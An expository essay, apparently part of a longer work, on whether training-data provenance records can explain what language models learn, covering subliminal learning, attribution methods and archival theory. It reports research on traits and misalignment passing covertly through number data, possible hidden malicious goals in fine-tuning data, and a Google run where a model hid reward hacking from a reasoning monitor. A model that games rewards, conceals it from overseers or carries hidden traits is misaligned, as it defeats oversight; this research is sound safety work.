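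One cause is rounding. Computers keep a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Processors working in parallel may finish their sums in a different order each time, and the tiny differences grow over millions of training steps.

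Non-determinism in training does not settle whether training data can be inferred from a finished model. Two models with different weights can still have learned from exactly the same text, and someone who wants to know whether a novel was in the training data does not need to reproduce the weights. It may be enough that the model can continue the novel's sentences. Historians have likewise learned a good deal about the French Revolution without being able to rerun it. How well inferences from a model's output work is an empirical question.

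Records would also be needed if training were deterministic. Even if a developer made a whole run repeatable, including the order of the data, which Donaghy and colleagues fixed for OPEN-1B, anyone repeating it would still need the files, the settings and the seed. Outsiders could then check the record by rerunning the training. Non-determinism removes that check, so the record is harder to trust but no more necessary. Cesarano and Monperrus nearly concede this. In their example, an attacker who controls the training machines produces a sabotaged model with valid paperwork, and a rerun proves nothing because an honest run would not have matched either.

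They also accept that the steps before training are largely deterministic, so a developer who still has the raw files and the code can rerun them and compare checksums. The team with the home-repair corpus could have regenerated a lost filter log this way.

Their paper makes a stronger case for recording decisions. A company may train several candidate models and release the one that passes a safety threshold. With a different threshold, it might have released another candidate, even with the same data and settings. A perfect rerun would not show why the company chose that model, so somebody has to record the threshold, just as they would a licence.

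### A love of owls in lists of numbers

The argument that origin can matter where content shows nothing rests mainly on one discovery. Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate text written by another, the teacher, and call this distillation. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from text that has nothing to do with them. *Nature* published the full study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The main experiment went like this:

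1. The researchers told a model to love owls, using a system prompt (an instruction placed before every conversation). This was the teacher.
2. They gave it short lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384", and asked it to continue them.
3. A filter threw out every answer that did not match a strict number format.
4. They took a copy of the original model, without the instruction, and fine-tuned it on the remaining lists. This was the student.
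5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

In experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's press notice *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Traits also passed to students through computer code. The researchers then used a misaligned teacher, meaning one that tends to give harmful answers, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Its students still became misaligned. When a user told one student model that they had had enough of their husband, it gave the reply that Live Science used as its headline, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

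Cloud and colleagues tried to find the traits in the filtered data. They read many examples themselves, asked other models to classify them, and put examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would detect the traits. None of these methods worked reliably.

Transfer depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Numbers from GPT-4.1 did affect GPT-4o, and vice versa, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

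A theorem in the study helps to explain this. If the student and teacher began with the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs. To see why in a simple case, let the student have weights θ and the teacher θ + d, where d is a small change that gives the teacher its trait. For any input, the two outputs differ by about Jd, where the matrix J holds the effect of each weight on each output. If training reduces the squared difference, the student's step is proportional to JᵀJd. The dot product of that step and d is dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|², which cannot be negative. The student may barely move towards the teacher, but it does not move away, even if every input is a request for numbers.

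This reasoning fails if the two models start from different weights, because each then has its own J. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. The owl teacher had the original weights and an extra instruction, so the theorem is at most suggestive for the main experiment.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect but found it uneven. Qwen2.5 students of a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of their answers about politicians, against 0.06% for the control. Some students went the other way, and became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved them. Ministral 8B, a European model, showed almost no effect. The team also trained a simple statistical classifier to tell a trait-bearing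 teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Whether it is a side effect of cheap fine-tuning

Most experiments on open models used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀, the result is W = W₀ + (α/r)BA, where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and α sets the size of the addition. The rank r is the width of B and the height of A, and a low rank allows only simple changes.

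Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the rank of the LoRA adapter. Before training, Qwen2.5 named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers generated by a model that favoured wolves, it did so 1.0% of the time at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Preferences for other animals peaked at other ranks, and a preference for dolphins never transferred. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, the effect disappeared.

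The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student was trained with a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. It chose the wolf 97.9% of the time when tested with that prompt but 0.9% of the time with Qwen's usual prompt, so a safety tester using the usual prompt would have seen nothing wrong.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports no effect from full fine-tuning in any of three open models. Even with LoRA, the effect appeared only when the training algorithm adjusted the step size separately for each weight.

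Some evidence supports the other side. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, trained only the student's embedding matrix, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This strengthened the effect and produced it in models that had shown none under the standard LoRA recipe. Cloud and colleagues had also found subliminal learning in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Results conflict even for a single model. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, got Llama students to name the target animal almost every time.

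"Artefact" therefore seems too strong a word, though the effect clearly depends on how developers train the student. The effect would matter in practice even if it occurred only with LoRA, because commercial fine-tuning services commonly use LoRA. The most consistent results came from OpenAI's service, whose method the company does not disclose, so researchers studying the value of provenance lack a full record of how some of their own models were trained. Van der Weijden and colleagues report that fine-tuning for the GPT-4 models in question is no longer available, so outsiders cannot repeat those experiments or find out whether they used LoRA.

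### Whether the numbers mean anything

Hadley and Gultepe argue that the trait passes through accidental quirks in the weights that teacher and student share, rather than through associations in the numbers. An example of such an association is that a teacher that loves cats might produce more nines because cats are supposed to have nine lives. If the trait were carried this way, a good enough audit of the content could find it.

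Hadley and Gultepe's main test was to add random noise to a model's weights and use the noisy version as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken the transfer if meaningful associations carry the trait, but strengthen it if accidental quirks do, because noise adds more of them. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma, a small Google model, and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They are cautious about this result because they tested two fairly small models, mostly with eight animals, and tried only one way of adding noise. Still, it fits the failure of transfer between unrelated models and an earlier finding that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the signal. Because the order of the numbers looks random, someone cleaning the data would have no obvious reason to preserve it, even though it helps carry the trait.

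Blank and colleagues found that the instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to a model's internal activity to push it towards a trait. The vector also slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces, and a student trained to imitate those numbers learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the instruction, the numbers lost nearly all their effect. Hadley and Gultepe could not find such a vector in students whose teachers had received an instruction, so the mechanism is still in dispute. Both teams think the numbers contain patterns specific to one particular model.

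Those marks can be detected with the right tools. Hu and colleagues start from the fact that the teacher's instruction changes the probability of every number the teacher writes. If the original model is given a guess s in place of the true instruction s\*, its average error in predicting the numbers equals a constant plus D(p(·|s\*) ‖ p(·|s)), which measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities. That distance is zero when s = s\*, so with unlimited, unfiltered data no instruction gives better predictions than the true one.

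There are too many possible instructions to search them all, so the team's program, SALVE, first finds a string of artificial tokens that makes the model predict the numbers well. It then has the model put that string into words and keeps the wordings that predict best. In 20 runs on numbers from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of the recovered instructions named the right animal, while none from seven other search methods did. So the claim that the content shows nothing is mostly false for an investigator who has the model that generated the numbers, although it holds for a person or a simple classifier with only the numbers.

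### What naming the generating model would have revealed

If the owl numbers had come with a record identifying GPT-4.1 as their source, a developer about to fine-tune GPT-4.1 would have learned that teacher and student shared a base model, the main condition for transfer. A developer working with Qwen could have worried less, though Hu and colleagues cite newer work in which traits transferred between different models when the teacher's questions covered a broad range of subjects.

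Owls would not have appeared in the record. Developers often train models on the output of closely related ones, so a warning triggered by a shared base model would flag many harmless datasets. The model's name is more useful to someone who already suspects a problem, because they then know which model to load into a program like SALVE.

Records of model-written text have to identify the exact model version that produced it. In the 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, the most common source of such text was "ChatGPT", with no version specified, at 15.0% of the synthetic datasets. An investigator with only that label does not know which base model to compare or load.

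The system prompt would have revealed the teacher's preference for owls immediately. It would also have helped the developer prevent the transfer, since *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that existing prevention methods require knowing the trait. One of them adds the trait-inducing prompt to the student's training examples. If the teacher got its trait from fine-tuning, there may be no revealing prompt to record, and the evidence would be in the teacher's own training record.

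Even a complete record of the teacher would not be enough to predict the student's traits. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured which answers became more likely after training. In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, telling a teacher to prefer emerald could boost green more than emerald in its student. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, told some teachers to hate cats. Their students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, about as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). Someone who read "You hate cats" in the record would probably have expected the students to name cats less often than the original model did.

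Amjith and colleagues also show that the trait can be discovered without a record. They compared each student's weights with those of its base model, translated the difference into words, and identified the trait of nearly every student without seeing the training data. Those students had just been through a single round of fine-tuning on one teacher's numbers, and a model with a longer and more mixed history would probably be harder to interpret. The method also requires the base model, so the investigator still needs that part of the provenance.

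Deliberate attacks are a harder case because an attacker would be unlikely to mention a malicious goal in the documentation. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that someone could give a model a hidden malicious goal, have it write useful fine-tuning data and publish the result. He thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies, and an honest record could help with accidents.

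Some hidden traits come from how examples were selected rather than who wrote them. Hu and colleagues also studied a technique that filters existing examples of preferred and rejected answers, keeping those that best agree with a trait prompt. Training on the selected examples made models flattering or misaligned, even when an unrelated model had done the selecting. A record could correctly name the author of every example without identifying the cause. To find it, a reader would need the manifest for the filtering step, including the prompt used to score the examples.

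## The case that a record of inputs does not show what a model learned

The ministry's file on the bridge shows that the official could have read the engineer's warning before signing the contract. It does not show whether the official would have signed if the engineer had never written, because nobody repeated the decision without the letter.

People who doubt that provenance records can explain a model make the same distinction about training data. A good enough record shows what went into a model, which is a historical question. But what the model learned from a particular document is a counterfactual question about how it would behave if its developers had left that document out, and a list of inputs describes only the run that took place. Someone could know every item on the list and still predict the outcome wrongly. In the subliminal learning experiments, for example, student models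 expressed a love of cats after training on numbers from a teacher model that expressed hatred of them.

### Fifty copies of one fact

Suppose 50 websites carry nearly the same article, which gives 1931 as the year a village bridge opened. The articles differ just enough that a filter for duplicates keeps them all, and a model trained on them gives the right year. To find out which article the answer came from, the developer retrains the model without one of them. The new model still answers 1931, because the other 49 are still in its training data. The same happens when any other single article is left out, so each one appears to have had no effect. If the developer removes all 50, the retrained model no longer gives the right year.

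In an invented example, each copy cuts the chance of a wrong answer by a fifth, so the chance of a right answer after n copies is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. With 50 copies, that chance is 99.999%. Removing one copy lowers it by 0.0004 percentage points. Fifty such effects add up to 0.02 points, but removing all 50 copies lowers the chance by almost 100 points.

A good record would list all 50 articles with their sites and dates. A reader would probably conclude from that list that the model learned the year from those articles, and here that would be right. But if the model had also picked up the year from a table of local bridges, removing all 50 articles would have changed nothing. This happens with grammar. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a training set. The models still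 learned the construction from related phrases that remained.

Counterfactual questions about training data also take several forms. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes removing a document, slightly changing its weight, and replacing the whole mixture. An estimate for one of these changes does not justify a conclusion about another. In the bridge example, removing the one article and removing every article that gives the year have opposite effects, and a novelist who asks whether a model "learned from" a book could mean either kind of removal.

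### Estimating the effect of one document

The direct way to measure a single document's effect is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without the document and comparing the results. Doing this for every document would take at least one training run per document, and Olmo 3's web pool had 9.8 billion documents after near-copies were removed. Because training is non-deterministic, the developer would also need several runs with each document and several without it to separate its effect from noise. Deleting a document also shifts all the later windows, so the two runs differ by more than that document.

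Training data attribution is the attempt to estimate such effects without all the retraining. Many of its methods rest on influence functions, which come from the statistics of the 1970s and which Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017. The score of a training document z for a query z′ is

τ(z, z′) = ∇L(z′, θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*)

The symbols mean the following:

- z′ is the text whose prediction needs explaining, such as a question together with the model's answer.
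- θ\* stands for the model's weights at the end of training.
- L(z, θ) is the loss, a number that is high when a model with weights θ predicts the text z badly.
- ∇L is the gradient of the loss. It has one entry per weight, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The raised T turns the column of numbers into a row, so that the whole product comes out as a single number.
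- H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights move, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula comes from giving z a little extra weight ε in the training loss. The model's best weights then move by about −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ\*), and the loss on the query changes by about −ετ(z, z′). Removing z from a set of n documents amounts to setting ε = −1/n, so the loss on the query should rise by τ/n. A positive score therefore means that z helped with the query.

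A model with a single weight shows how good the approximation is. It predicts the same number θ for everything, with loss ½(θ − z)², and its training data are 1, 2, 3 and 6. Training sets θ to their average, 3, and H is 1. For the query 5, the gradient is 3 − 5 = −2. For the training point 6, it is 3 − 6 = −3, so the score is (−2)(−3) = 6, and the formula predicts that removing the 6 will raise the query's loss by 6/4 = 1.5. Retraining without it gives θ = 2, and the loss rises by 2.5, from 2 to 4.5. For the training point 2, the formula predicts a fall of 0.5, and retraining gives a fall of 0.61. The formula gets the signs and the ranking right but the sizes wrong, because removing a quarter of the data is a large change.

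One document among billions is a small change, but language models break the formula's other assumptions. The formula requires weights at a true minimum of the loss, and developers rarely train that far. The loss can also be flat or curve downwards in some directions, which leaves H without a usable inverse. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the standard repairs move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect it should measure. For a model with a billion weights, H also has 10¹⁸ entries, so every practical method replaces it with something much smaller.

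### Testing the estimates

One common test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. It works like this:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data and train a model on each.
2. Measure how well each of these models handles the query.
3. Predict the same results from the attribution scores alone, by adding up τ(z, z′) over the documents in each subset.
4. Compute the correlation between the predictions and the measurements. A score of 1 means they agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

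Computing the LDS takes hundreds of retraining runs. Nautival (2026), in *Traceprop*, had enough compute to do this for a small transformer but not for models of a billion weights or more, so the LDS is most informative about models that few people use.

The test also misses the influence of repeated facts. If each subset is a random half of the corpus, it contains about 25 of the 50 articles on the bridge, and the chance that it contains none is roughly one in a quadrillion. Every retrained model can still give the year, so the test would not penalize a method that scored all 50 articles at zero. To measure their combined effect, researchers have to deliberately remove all 50.

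### Removing grammar and facts on purpose

Sindlinger and colleagues picked a property, such as a point of grammar, and trained one model on a whole corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had the property. If only the model trained on the whole corpus got the test sentences right, it must have learned the property from the removed sentences, and a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly. The models followed the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens.

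The removal worked well for some of the grammar. On words such as "anymore", which need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore"), the largest full model scored 86% and its counterpart scored 54%, close to guessing. Removal worked less well for facts. The team trained a model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts whose two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together in at least ten sentences. It got about 660 of them right. The team then removed the sentences that named both, along with many that named only one, and retrained. The new model lost 261 of those facts and kept about 400. Some of the 400 may be lucky guesses, or cases where the filter missed another spelling of a name, but a reader who had checked the record for sentences stating each fact would have expected the model to lose nearly all of the 660.

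The retrained models also got some facts right that the models trained on the full corpus had got wrong. Without the sentences about Warsaw, for example, they correctly named Prague rather than Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic. Someone reading a record of what the corpus contained about Prague would have had no reason to expect this.

The attribution methods had mixed success at finding the removed sentences. The researchers ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced a correct test sentence than an incorrect one, and looked at the top ten:

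| Property | Example | Share of the top ten with the property, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars, not "there are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words like "anymore" | Which girls ran? | 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself, not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on general text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | The same | 26% |

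An investigator outside a laboratory would often do worse, because this ranking requires an incorrect counterpart for each sentence. Without it, the scores no longer identified the right sentences for pronouns or words like "anymore".

Many of the misses are reasonable, though. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model with "the boy hurt himself". For Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top sentences named only one of the two things in the fact, and 19% named both. The method could have failed, or the model may have relied on sentences that never state the fact, which would fit with how many facts survived the removal. The researchers attribute some of the misses to their scaling, which favours very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

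### Made-up facts in up to fifty documents

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment very similar to the example of the 50 articles. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, on invented facts, so the model could not have learned them anywhere else. In one task, a made-up function always returned the same made-up value. In another, fictitious rules sent objects to different queues. They stated each fact in 1 to 50 differently worded documents and measured how many of those documents each attribution method found.

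A method called TRAK found about 90% of the documents for the made-up functions when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10% when each fact had 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. When irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions were added, TRAK found almost nothing. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method got above 32%.

Yu and colleagues trace the failure to two habits of these methods. They average over a whole document, though only a few tokens carry the fact, and they use the ordinary training loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The team tried −log(p/(1 − p)) instead, known as the negative log-odds. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in length:

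∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log(p/(1 − p)))

When the model is 99% sure of a token, the gradient from the ordinary loss is a hundredth the size of the gradient from the changed loss. So the better the model has learned a fact, the harder it is for the ordinary gradient comparison to detect the documents that state it. In one setting with 50 documents per fact and the distracting documents included, a simple gradient comparison found 1% of the right documents. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 30%, changing the loss raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Across six methods, the two changes together added between 35 and 72 percentage points.

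The original methods may not have been wrong, however. If 50 documents state a fact, removing any one of them does almost nothing, so an accurate estimate of the leave-one-out effect should be close to zero. A method that estimated this effect perfectly could do badly on this benchmark. The corrected scores seem instead to identify which documents state the fact, which is probably what most people want to know. They also help predict the effect of removing a group of documents. On an older benchmark of real facts, the researchers removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. At the largest number of removals, using the corrected scores increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC.

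The two studies got different results for BM25, a search-engine formula that needs much less computation. It ranks documents by the words they share with the query and does not use the model. It did very well on the invented facts, but Sindlinger and colleagues found it worse than the best attribution method on real ones. Most of this difference comes from the design of the tests. An invented function has a name that appears nowhere else, which makes its documents easy to find. When correct sentences are compared with incorrect ones, the words they share cancel out, and BM25 is left with only the answer, such as "France". When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone, BM25 did much better.

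The two studies also differ on which attribution method works best. TrackStar was the best on facts in one study, but in the other it was among the methods that found less than 35% of the documents for the made-up functions. One team trained small models from scratch and the other fine-tuned a much larger one, so a ranking of methods from either may not carry over. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Methods that use the same kind of information agreed moderately well, but those that use different kinds, such as gradients and shared words, agreed little. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that these methods capture different notions of influence. A report that names "the most influential documents" therefore means little unless it also names the method.

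### Following an example through the rest of training

Influence functions look only at the finished weights. Trajectory-based methods start at the step where the model received an example and follow its effect through every later step. They ask what would have happened if the example had been missing from that one step and everything else had stayed the same, which avoids the problem of shifting windows. For an example z at step t, the estimate is

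ηₜ ∇L(z′, θ\*)ᵀ M ∇L(z, θₜ)

θₜ is the weights at step t, and ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in a step. M is the product of the terms I − ηₛHₛ for every later step s, where I is the identity matrix and Hₛ is the Hessian at that step. Each term describes how one later step shrinks, stretches or turns the change in the weights caused by leaving the example out.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared such estimates with models they had actually retrained without the example at that step. The main error they found is easy to describe. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but nearly all current models train with AdamW, an algorithm that also keeps running averages of earlier gradients and adjusts the size of the step for each weight. A missing example therefore affects later steps through those averages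 too. The team derived a version for AdamW and measured how well each version ranked the examples, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relation:

| Model and data | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| The same | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
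| The same | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| The same | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Following the right algorithm helped in every case. In the worst case the improvement was sixfold, but only from almost nothing to very little. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps still to come, because each step adds a small error. Estimates are therefore worst for what a model received early. Pretraining a large model takes far more steps than any of these experiments, so these methods would be at their weakest for most of its corpus.

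The correlation of 0.84 does not conflict with the poor results on facts, because the studies tested different things. Deng and colleagues tested whether a method can predict very small changes in loss, while the other two teams tested whether the top of the list contains the documents one would expect. Yu and colleagues remark that agreement with retraining does not guarantee good retrieval. For the 50 articles, a trajectory method could correctly show that skipping any one of them at one step made no difference, but this would not help anyone find the source of the year.

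### Acting on the scores

If attribution scores measured what a model learned from its data, developers could use them to change its behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this with four open models and one behaviour, declining to answer questions that have no known answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by influence on this behaviour, then retrained the models with the top or bottom 2.5% either deleted or counted twice. They kept the order of the data fixed so that reshuffling could not explain any difference.

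The effects were weak and unstable, sometimes went the wrong way, and were not reliably larger than those of changing random examples. The team then kept the same examples but replaced the answers with either refusals or attempts to answer. This moved the habit strongly in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did. The scores were useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, but they did not predict the effect of removing examples or giving them more weight, which is what the formula is meant to estimate.

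Matlin and colleagues describe a similar result for toxic language. Coalson and colleagues scored documents by their influence on a small model's toxicity. Dropping the top 10% reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the team scored individual tokens instead and penalized only dense clusters of high-scoring ones, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. Yu and colleagues also found that whole-document scores hide the few tokens that matter.

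In their own retraining test, though, deleting the top-ranked documents did remove facts. This is probably because a fact often depends on a limited number of documents, while a habit such as rudeness or caution depends on a large part of the corpus. There may be no short list of documents that taught a habit, whatever method is used to look for one.

### Saving the gradients during training

Attribution usually happens after training, when a program goes through all the data again to compute a gradient for each example. The training software already computed those gradients once and discarded them. Nautival's program, Traceprop, keeps a compressed copy of each.

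Traceprop uses the simple form of a layer's gradient. For every token, it has the numbers that enter the layer, a, and the gradient at the layer's output, g. Each entry of the gradient for the layer's weights is an entry of g times an entry of a, summed over the tokens. Traceprop multiplies g and a by small random matrices, which makes them much shorter while keeping comparisons between gradients right on average, and stores the product of the shortened versions. It also uses g and a to build two small tables that stand in for the Hessian. To answer a later query, it compresses the query's gradient in the same way and compares it with the stored ones, without training again or going back through the data.

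Nautival measured how much time this adds to LoRA fine-tuning of Pythia models, a family of open models made for research. The comparison is LogIX, an existing tool that can also save gradients during training:

| Model | Traceprop | LogIX, fastest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 11.3% | 27.0% |

In its default setting, LogIX added 148% overhead at the smaller size because it needs a separate pass over the data. The two rows of the table differ in numerical precision as well as size, so they do not establish a trend, and Nautival does not know why Traceprop's overhead grew. On a small transformer, where hundreds of retraining runs were practical, the tools performed equally well, with an LDS of 0.641 for Traceprop and 0.639 for LogIX.

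Attribution methods did badly in two other tests. Nautival fine-tuned a Pythia model of 160 million weights to tell positive from negative film reviews, and no method scored above 0.07. He suggests that a pretrained model has already learned most of what such a task requires, so it depends very little on any one new example. If so, the methods failed because there was little to find. The other test was to find deliberately mislabelled examples, and attribution did no better than measuring the length of each example's gradient. For spotting planted triggers, comparing the model's internal activity worked better than any attribution score.

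### Whether this is record-keeping

Attribution from a finished model is a kind of reconstruction. Traceprop's file is harder to classify because the training software writes it during the run, as a by-product of its ordinary work, much as a German registry logged a letter on arrival. The file would also be difficult to replace. The gradient of an example at step 40 depends on the weights at that step, and a developer who has neither saved those weights nor made the run repeatable cannot compute it again. In a small comparison, gradients saved during training did at least as well as gradients from the final model, though the differences were within the noise.

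An archivist could reasonably accept the stored gradients as records, because they document the direction in which an example pushed the weights at a given step. But a list of influential documents is an interpretation that somebody produces later by choosing a query, a way of comparing gradients and an approximation of the Hessian, and a different choice gives a different list. Similarly, the stamp on the engineer's letter is a record, while the claim that the warning would have stopped the contract is somebody's conclusion from it.

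The file would be large but not unreasonably so. Traceprop stores 2 kilobytes per example in its most compact form, which covers only the last layers and leaves out the two tables. A pretraining run of 10 trillion tokens, or 2.4 billion sequences, would need about 5 terabytes, compared with 40 terabytes for the text. Nobody has tried this at that scale. An "example" in pretraining would also be a packed window, so a high score for window 18,204 of the home-repair corpus could be due to Ana's advice about burning fence posts or to the Victorian novel before it. To tell them apart, a developer would need the index from windows to documents, and preferably separate scores for each part of the window.

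### Attribution needs a record too

Someone who favours records can reply that every method described here starts from the training data. The formula contains ∇L(z, θ\*), and nobody can compute the gradient of a document they do not have. Trajectory methods need more than the data. Deng and colleagues can match the batches, the order of the data and the changes in learning rate by replaying the recorded training log. Traceprop labels each gradient with its source file. The experiments were possible only because the researchers had assembled the data and knew what was in them.

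Attribution cannot fill gaps in the record, either. The formula gives a score for any text, and if the model did not train on that text, the score estimates the effect that adding it would have had. A high score for a novel is therefore no evidence that the novel was in the corpus. Testing for that is a separate problem, called membership inference. Scoring texts outside the training set can be useful when the record is good. The team with the home-repair corpus could estimate how the arsenic warning removed by a filter would have changed the model's advice, but only because they had logged the removal and kept the raw text.

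With a complete enough record of the data, code, settings and seeds, a developer could answer the counterfactual question by retraining the model without the 50 articles. The record makes this experiment possible but does not contain its result, and for a large model the experiment may cost more than anyone will pay.

The reply shows that attribution cannot replace records, but it leaves open whether records can replace attribution, and for some purposes people will want both. If a company wanted to pay writers according to their effect on a model, payments based on leave-one-out scores would give the writers of the 50 articles almost nothing, while payments based on a count from the record would cover all 50. Neither is obviously fair, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in attribution could lead to unfair payments and misplaced blame. A novelist who only wants to know whether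 a company copied her book needs the record, because her question is about what the company did.

### The same inputs with a different objective

A list of training text also leaves out what the training software rewarded. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's post about a model it released that autumn, describes a run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing a program that works only for the cases in the test. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small run that was not part of training Argon or any other production model.

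Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop.

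Both runs could have used the same prompts, and a list of those prompts would not explain why one model went quiet. This is a good objection to records that contain only data, but developers can answer much of it by recording more. The reinforcement learning log already has to include the grader's version and the checks it applied, and developers could also record which parts of the model's output the grader could see. An investigator would then know where to look for the cause, but would still have to examine the model's solutions, as Google did, to find out that the hacking had continued.

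## The case that provenance is an interpretation and never complete

Since the 1990s, some archivists have argued that a provenance record can never be complete, because somebody decides what to write down, usually for a purpose, and leaves the rest out. Developers can answer many complaints about a record by adding to it, for example by noting which text a grader had access to, but on this view it remains one interpretation of where something came from. These archivists think readers should ask who made it and why, as they would of the records it describes.

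### Archivists as co-authors

*Seeing Archives* (Nesmith, 2002) argues that archivists' modesty about their work hides how much they do. An older generation thought that archivists added nothing. Hilary Jenkinson of Britain's Public Record Office claimed in 1947 that archives come together by a natural process and are as much an organism as a tree. One of Nesmith's examples is Douglas Brymner, the first head of what became the National Archives of Canada, who called arranging records "purely mechanical". Brymner also reported that he had worked alone, with "full scope to adopt any system I chose", and had put the papers in chronological order no matter who had written them.

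This example proves less than Nesmith wants, because Brymner was breaking the rule of provenance. His better argument is that archivists who follow the rule still have to describe where the records came from, and he thinks they have usually stopped too early, at the name of one person, family or office. His definition of provenance includes the society and ideas that shaped the people who made the records, the functions the records served, what the technology of the time could capture, and everything later custodians did to them.

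In a 2006 article, Nesmith called this wider idea societal provenance and applied it to a journal that the fur trader Johann Steinbruck kept in 1802 and 1803. Steinbruck had married an Aboriginal woman and, apparently short of paper, wrote on birchbark, as Aboriginal communities did. Nesmith counts those communities and their relations with Europeans as part of the journal's provenance, along with the family that preserved it and the editors and translators who turned it into a coffee-table book in 1999. A conventional catalogue would instead name Steinbruck or his employer, the North West Company, as the creator.

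That account is more useful to a historian than a name on a label, but it can always be extended. If everything that shaped a record belongs to its provenance, any written provenance is a selection, and two careful archivists could write different ones without either making a mistake. Nesmith accepts this and doubts that a professional standard will ever settle which context counts.

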